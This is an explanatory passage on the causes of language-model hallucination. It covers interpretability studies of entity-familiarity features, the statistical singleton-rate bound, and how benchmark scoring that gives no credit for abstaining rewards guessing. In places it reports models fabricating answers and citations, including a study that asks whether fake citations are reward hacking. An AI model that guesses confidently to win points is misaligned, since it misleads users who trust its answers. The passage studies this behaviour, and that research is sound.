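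A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One built for Qwen3-1.7B uses 50 of 32,768 entries for each hidden state. The entries are called features. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text on which it is active, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

Each feature corresponds to a direction $d$, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Researchers can strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of that direction while the model is running:

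$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

This is called steering. If the answers change as expected from the label, and random directions don't have the same effect, that is evidence that the feature helps determine the answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for attributes of every entity, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between, so the two groups probably look more distinct than familiar and unfamiliar names would in ordinary use.

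For each feature, they measured the share of known names, $f^{\text{known}}$, and of unknown names, $f^{\text{unknown}}$, on whose last token it was active. The separation score for detecting unknown names is the difference:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two. The score for detecting known names instead subtracts the unknown percentage from the known one. To find features that work for all four types of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score on any type. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

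In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature fires on "LeBron James" in a question about when the player was born. For "Wilson Brown", an invented player, the top unknown-name feature fires instead. That feature also fires on the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine", though every word in those titles is common. So the model can detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar words, which matters for terms like "blue freeze".

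The features worked less well on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-name feature fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name feature fired on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-name feature fired more often in all three models, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in the Gemma models. Some titles may have appeared in the training data or resembled older titles.

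On general web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token, at most 0.07 in any of the three models. They checked this because the next token of a famous name is easier to predict, so the features might merely have been responding to improbable tokens.

They then tested whether the features affect abstention, which such studies usually call refusal. They put 100 questions about unknown entities of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already refused some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and the model even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered refusals slightly. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-name feature caused it to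 make up an answer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights also greatly reduced refusals.

The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing sign of unfamiliarity to a new response rather than creating the sign.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The added vector was also large, roughly twice the size of the hidden state, and adding more of a feature did not always strengthen its effect. Gemma 2 2B normally answered Berlin when asked where an unfamiliar player called Leo Barnhorst was born. With moderate amounts of the unknown-name feature added, it wrote that it had no such information, but with somewhat more it described him as a professional soccer player.

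The features also affect how strongly the model attends to the name. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature on a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the known-name feature on an unknown name increased it. The unknown-name feature therefore appears to interfere with the last step of recall, in which these heads extract an attribute.

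To check this, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The top known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The top unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. (The second-ranked feature in that model did much better, with nine.)

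### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they influence one another. Their main example was Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

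In the chat, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that promote the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so the model starts out inclined to refuse. A second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens this inclination and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

A familiar name can override this default. "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model refuses in Batkin's case because nothing about the name suppresses that group, so it doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown.

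The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects appeared only with interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

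Their account also suggests why models give false answers about half-familiar names. When they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model replied that it could not confidently name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

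Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually refused to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name probably turned off the default refusal even though the model had no reliable memory of his papers. This case study covers only one question, but its result fits the rare terms described earlier, where a model has learned little about a Latin name except that it belongs to a beetle.

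Neither study tested invented idioms or technical terms. "You can't lick a badger twice" contains no name that could trigger a name detector, so these results can't show whether such a mechanism would have prevented the explanation.

### What the wording of a question gives away

A probe that predicts refusals or errors may rely on features of the question rather than on what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor could score well overall by learning that the model usually gets history questions wrong, but it would wrongly predict a failure on Lincoln.

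Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much difference this makes, using 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 cover well-known facts and 153 cover obscure ones, all from before the models' cutoff, and 488 cover later events. Without the obscure questions, a probe that only detects recent dates could appear to detect ignorance.

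For each model, Kazei trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. He also trained four classifiers that used only the question's wording and properties such as its length, subject area and expected difficulty. The table gives the probe's lead over the best of these classifiers, in percentage points. The last two columns give results for two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

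| Model | Refusal or wrong answer? (Kazei's questions) | Correct answer? (PopQA) | Correct answer? (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

The first column shows that the hidden states of Qwen and Gemma contain information about an upcoming refusal that the question itself does not. Llama's 2.2-point difference is within the noise. But as Kazei points out, a model's late hidden state has to contain something about the words it is about to write. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness at all. On Kazei's own questions, the correctness probe for Qwen beat the text classifiers by at most 3 points, which is also within the noise.

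Qwen's refusals are weak evidence of self-knowledge for another reason. The model refused 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff, and nearly every question in that group names a year. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Its refusals usually began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so a recent date seems to have triggered them, rather than any sign that the fact was missing.

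Llama's large leads on PopQA and TriviaQA are better evidence that a model has information about its own knowledge. The leads fell only to 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei left out the questions Llama had refused, so the probe was mostly separating right answers from wrong ones. When he applied a probe trained on one question set to another, it also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Size does not explain why Llama's leads were larger than Qwen's, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's post-training, which included examples of refusing questions that the model had got confidently wrong. That is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways.

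Kazei did not systematically check the reference answers to the questions before the experiments. A later automated audit of 400 of them flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. Such errors matter more for the correctness results than for the refusal results, because identifying a refusal doesn't require knowing the right answer.

### Pushing a model into a refusal

Kazei also steered the models by shifting the hidden state once, just before the answer began, along the direction that the refusal probe had found. For Qwen, he used 30 questions that the model normally got wrong, 30 that it refused and 30 that it got right. The table gives the size of each shift relative to the hidden state.

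| Normal answer | Push | Answers opening like a refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9× towards refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Wrong | 1.8× towards refusal | 100% | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | 1.2× away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong answers |
| Correct | 1.2× away from refusal | 0% | 93% still correct |
| Correct | 1.8× towards refusal | 100% | 53% still correct |

Pushing the hidden state along this direction could make almost every wrong answer start like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and went on to answer the question. Doubling the push made no difference. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing the hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond the opening words.

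Pushing the other way removed refusals but rarely uncovered a correct answer. That suggests that Qwen was not withholding facts it had learned.

Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. A very large push turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama normally refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to test.

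Kazei argues that Qwen's default is the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Qwen attempts an answer unless something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. He searched all 32,768 features of Qwen's sparse autoencoder for one that marks made-up answers and found none, although the autoencoder captures only about half of the variation in the model's hidden states. Made-up answers may come from the ordinary answering process when the fact is missing.

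*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise people and other named entities, also found differences between models. Some often refused when a name was obscure, while others never refused and always wrote a confident biography. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an untested model refuses unless a name is familiar.

These findings are consistent with the work on familiarity features. Ferrando and colleagues examined the name itself in the middle layers, whereas Kazei examined the end of the prompt (in the last layer, for Qwen), when the model is about to write its first word. A model could detect that a name is unfamiliar without having learned a strong link between unfamiliarity and refusal.

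### Other languages and larger models

The familiarity signal also appears in Polish. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The 504 questions covered four types of name (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), divided equally among famous, obscure and invented names. Probes distinguished famous names from obscure but real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 where 0.5 is chance, so they were not just detecting strings that looked fake. Probes trained on one type of name usually worked on the others, but did much worse when the wording of the question also changed, the kind of problem Kazei's controls are meant to catch.

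In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied false presuppositions in eight languages, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. They paired questions such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" with corrected versions, in this case naming OpenAI. Every name in the false question is familiar, so detecting familiarity would not help, and the two questions are so similar that their wording gives a probe few clues. Probes were still right close to 90% of the time in the better cases. One trained on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for English questions scored 89% in English and 79% in Khmer. A simple mathematical mapping between languages closed most such gaps.

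Xiao and colleagues argue that models make too little use of this information when they answer. As evidence, they report that a hint that the premise might be false raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on false-premise questions from 58.5% to 72.1% in English and from 55.8% to 73.5% in Malay. But the hint gave the model part of the answer. The comparison also left out questions with true premises, so a model that became more likely to reject any premise, true or false, would also have improved.

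### Do models know what they know?

The evidence here indicates that many language models register how familiar a name is before they answer. This is a narrower claim than the one Kadavath and colleagues made in 2022, that models "mostly know what they know". *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats the familiarity signal as a measure of how often a name appeared in training, not of truth. Brzezinka likewise found that familiarity and factual reliability change differently as models get larger.

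A familiarity signal should help most with invented names and terms newer than the cutoff, because the model has learned nothing about them. It is less useful for the Karpathy kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. Hallucinations without that basis form a distinct cluster in the hidden states, but those that draw on learned knowledge are much more varied, and training a model to refuse in those cases works poorly.

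The results for Llama suggest that some models' internal signals represent more than whether a name is familiar, and later studies use such signals to estimate confidence. But these signals help the user only if they affect the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the familiarity features changed this only slightly.

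## Why training leads models to guess

A model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer, because training does not reliably link that signal to abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

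*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, explains guessing in two parts. First, base training produces false statements about certain facts even if every sentence in the training data is true. Later, tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess. The first part goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), and the 2025 preprint added the second. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

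### Facts without a pattern

The statistical half concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Someone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared. But you can't work out a stranger's birthday from knowing what birthdays are, so a model that never saw the date can only guess.

The theory estimates how common such gaps are from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

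This number can be used to estimate how often new people will come up, by a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people who came up only once, then about a fifth of future statements will concern people who haven't come up before. A base model that imitates the text well will also state birthdays for such people about a fifth of the time, and nearly all of those will be false because it has 365 dates to choose from.

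The singletons matter because they indicate how many similar facts are missing from the data, and the errors in the proof come from those missing facts. A model may well get the singletons themselves right, for example by memorising a birthday from one obituary.

The version in *Nature* holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

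Here, err is the share of the model's responses that are false, sr is the singleton rate, and $N$ is the number of training examples. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, is a good approximation for very large datasets, because the same theorem shows that a calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20.1% in the 100-million case.

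The proof makes several assumptions:

- All the training data is true, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from the possible ones and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data does.

The bound is also only informative if $\delta$ is small. For the set of responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one occurs in the training distribution. A small $\delta$ is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, where a forecaster's "30% chance of rain" comes true on about 30% of such days. Base training tends to remove the difference, because if the model wrote those responses too often, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the training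 penalty.

In the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid response and can appear in the training data. But a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does, and obituaries rarely say that the person's birth date is unknown. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly and its $\delta$ would be large.

### Writing compared with judging

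The more general proof compares writing a text with judging one. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The "Is-It-Valid" problem is to tell them apart in a mixture. Half of the items are valid texts, appearing in the same proportions as in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items this judge gets wrong, then

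$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from the two ways of misjudging a text. The judge labels an error as valid only when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of writing errors as to the rate of judging errors.

The judge can also label valid texts as errors, when the model gives them a probability below the cut-off. A calibrated model writes texts below the cut-off about as often as they occur in the training distribution, where all of them are valid. But valid texts below the cut-off can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of everything the model writes, so the rest of its below-cut-off texts must be errors.

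The formula can be nearly exact. For example, a stranger's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge labels every date an error and misclassifies the correct half of the mixture. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Picking a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

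This proof doesn't depend on how a model works internally or on whether it writes one token at a time. It also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. They class DeepSeek-V3 as a poor model for the task because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

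### What the bound means for rare and invented terms

Rare terms fit the theory fairly well. If many beetle species appear only once in the training text, many more probably don't appear at all, and a base model that completes a sentence about the habitat of one of these missing species will often be wrong. But the bound is an average over a whole class of facts, so it can't predict whether the model will be wrong about any particular beetle. Facts about beetles are also not completely arbitrary, because a species often lives much like its close relatives.

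The singleton theorem doesn't cover invented terms. It assumes that each question has a right answer and that questions resemble the training data, but a person who doesn't exist has no birthday. Kalai and Vempala treat such questions as a separate cause of hallucination. Their example is a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no factual completion. The model could still write that it has no idea, but they note that this is unlikely if the training text contains no such retractions.

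The bound also doesn't mean that an assistant has to answer. It applies to calibrated models, and developers can deliberately use post-training to make a model less calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. So the first half of the argument explains why developers start with a model that invents things, but not why an assistant still does so after post-training.

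### Rare facts and limited memory

Researchers had measured the effect of rarity before the theory took its current form. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in TriviaQA. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. Removing relevant documents and retraining a smaller model lowered its accuracy on the affected questions.

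In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the singleton rate affects hallucination. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. The false share was about half the singleton rate, which the theory allows because miscalibration also rose. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

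Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on made-up biographies, and lower singleton rates were again associated with fewer hallucinations. They then repeated 5% of the training examples ten times to make the models overconfident about those examples. Repeating them late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in T5-Small. But late repetition increased hallucinations in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to current chatbots, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. The link between singleton rate and hallucination therefore looks more dependable than repetition as a remedy, although these models are all tiny by current standards.

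Singletons can't be the whole explanation, because models also make mistakes about facts that appear many times in their training data. Titles of academic papers are the standard example. A title usually appears on the author's website, in several indexes and in other papers' references, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may not have enough capacity to store all the titles along with everything else.

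Storing arbitrary facts takes up space. Recording which of 365 dates is someone's birthday takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, and no rule can reduce that if the dates are random. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses this kind of limit to derive a lower bound on errors, combining facts that were in the training data but that the model could not store with facts that were never in the data. Work on compression surveyed in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) suggests that a model with limited capacity will favour frequent facts over rare ones, so facts about rare terms would be the first it fails to store.

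In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat a model as a compressed list of facts, used to tell those facts from other plausible claims. They prove that when memory is limited and facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the most efficient strategy gives some false claims high confidence, even if the training data is perfect and complete. The setting is idealised, and real training may not find the optimal strategy. Still, the result could explain why a model sometimes treats an invented name as real, and why adding more true text would not completely prevent this.

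Models sometimes make false claims because of their training text. HALOGEN, a benchmark that Ravichander and colleagues released in 2025, breaks models' answers into individual claims, checks them automatically, and traces some of the false ones back to large collections of training text. It sorts these into three groups: the text contained the correct fact but the model recalled it wrongly, the text contained the false claim, or the text supported neither. No single group dominated. Models named the wrong universities for US senators even when the right ones were in the text, while many of the non-existent software packages in generated code did appear in the text. A false definition of an invented term would normally belong to the third group, fabrication.

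### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Post-training can encourage guessing even before anybody grades an answer. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on an expert's correct answer about an obscure beetle, but the base model had learned nothing about this beetle. The example teaches the model little about beetles in general, but it makes the model more likely to give a specific, confident answer the next time a question contains an unfamiliar name.

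Two papers from 2024 support this account. In one, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to hallucinate about other things. Hallucination first fell and later rose, as Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern. This suggests that stopping training early, or leaving out unfamiliar facts, would avoid much of the harm.

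Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions come to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model makes up specific facts if those examples contain specific facts, but tends to write "I don't know" if they contain that instead. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to abstain, but a dataset of flawless expert answers can teach it to make up facts if nobody checks which of those answers the base model could have given.

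### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a question correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 10 points and gives about 90 false answers, while a model that always abstains gets no points but gives no false answers. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

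A penalty for errors changes this. If the chance of being right is $p$ and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Setting $L = t/(1-t)$ makes the average score for answering positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. So an examiner who wants answers only above 75% confidence should set the penalty at 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The table gives the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

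| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

(The penalty for 75% is 3, as in the *Nature* paper. The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists it as 2.) Examiners can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for "I don't know".

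Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if all the well-known tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

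Two small OpenAI models show how much the scoring can hide. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured the following shares of all questions:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

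Under normal conditions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy under normal conditions came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

Guessing the definition of an invented term can't raise a model's score, but if wrong answers aren't penalized, it can't lower the score either. Most benchmarks contain only questions that have answers, so a model that developers select for its scores on them learns to attempt an answer whenever a term is unfamiliar. It presumably does the same with invented terms, since it often can't tell them from real terms it doesn't know.

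### Does grading actually cause the guessing?

The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns more points, but not that benchmarks made current models behave this way. Benchmark scores influence models' behaviour only if developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models, or use similar scoring as a reward in post-training. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers do optimise for such scores, which is very plausible, but they don't trace the effect in any particular model. In a talk on the preprint, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

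The *Nature* version adds an experiment in which four leading models of the time answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the technique improved the score at every penalty tested.

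That result is less impressive when there is no penalty, because in that case the researchers used a different technique, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. More generally, the experiment shows that open rubrics would make a hallucination remedy look good to developers, but not whether developers would then adopt it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some of which had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the post-trained ones. Explicitly asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more, an effect 47.8 percentage points larger than in base models. Asking for an answer of similar length without citations had a smaller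 effect, so part of the increase was specific to citations.

The base model's low figure need not mean that it is more honest, because a model that rarely offers a citation has few chances to invent one. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that base models hallucinate and post-training helps. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, but this did not happen. Models that have simply learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. He concludes that reward for fake citations is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. That seems right, and it applies equally to the wider argument about benchmarks.

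### Objections and replies

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal representation of what it knows. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is, not whether it is true. They say better incentives can change the style of the output, but only an outside check can stop hallucinations. They cite their own "Licensing Oracle", which compares each claim with a structured database and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails the check. They report that it never abstained wrongly.

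OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the preprint, responds to claims that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn refusal as a pattern, so their case depends on the claim that nothing inside the model indicates when to refuse. The familiarity features in Gemma and Claude are evidence against that claim. So is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which the 27-billion-parameter Gemma abstained more often on questions where its measured confidence was low. Without instructions about a threshold, it tended to abstain when confidence fell below about 39%, and it abstained more when the researchers told it to require higher confidence.

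Ackermann and Emanuilov argue more convincingly that no reward can supply a missing fact. But the success of an outside check doesn't show that training must fail. Their oracle also depends on its database, so it would reject a true statement about a product launched last week unless someone had added the product.

Another objection is that the theory's assumptions are unrealistic. Real training data contains mistakes, facts can be worded in many ways, and users ask about things that the training text rarely discusses. Kalai and colleagues reply that each of these should make errors more common, so the bound is if anything too low. This is persuasive for mistakes in the data, though they expect it rather than prove it. A more serious limit is that the theory assumes calibration, which post-trained models often lack. They accept this, and say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated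 in their sense. The bound therefore gives no minimum hallucination rate for any assistant that people use.

The most practical objection to new scoring rules is that they may not change what models do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, and their average scores fell well below zero. The confidence they expressed hardly changed, so they had usable estimates but failed to act on them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but still did not choose the best strategy. In another, a plain instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

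Kalai and colleagues' own results are mixed in the same way. In nearly every case, their four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

The reply is that the proposal concerns how developers build future models. Current models were mostly rewarded for guessing in training, so the theory roughly predicts that they will fail to obey a penalty stated in the prompt. That is fair, but it means that tests on existing models can neither refute nor confirm the proposal. The obvious next step is to train models on such penalties, which has proved harder than the formula suggests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts that failed to make a single model follow many different thresholds.

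Kalai and colleagues argue that search engines and larger models won't raise accuracy to 100%, because some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. Questions about invented terms are a clear example. When a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or admit that it doesn't know, and right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for admitting it.

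Even if open rubrics succeed, users will still rarely state how confident they want a model to be, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. Someone who asks what "PGGB" stands for doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points, so the assistant has to estimate from the context how serious an error would be.

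## How guessing is scored, and how current models score

A test can show whether a model guesses or abstains only if it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Even then, the same set of answers can produce several "hallucination rates", because researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on the other 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all the questions, 25% of the 80 it attempted, and 50% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

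The 20% estimates how often a person who asks such questions will get a false answer. The 25% matters more to someone already reading an answer, because it estimates the chance that an attempted answer is wrong. The 50% is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It comes closest of the three to measuring what a model does when it lacks the information, although it excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct.

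The table compares this model, A, with two other imaginary models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempts | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 75 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 21% | 80% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 85 | 5% | 33% | 6% |

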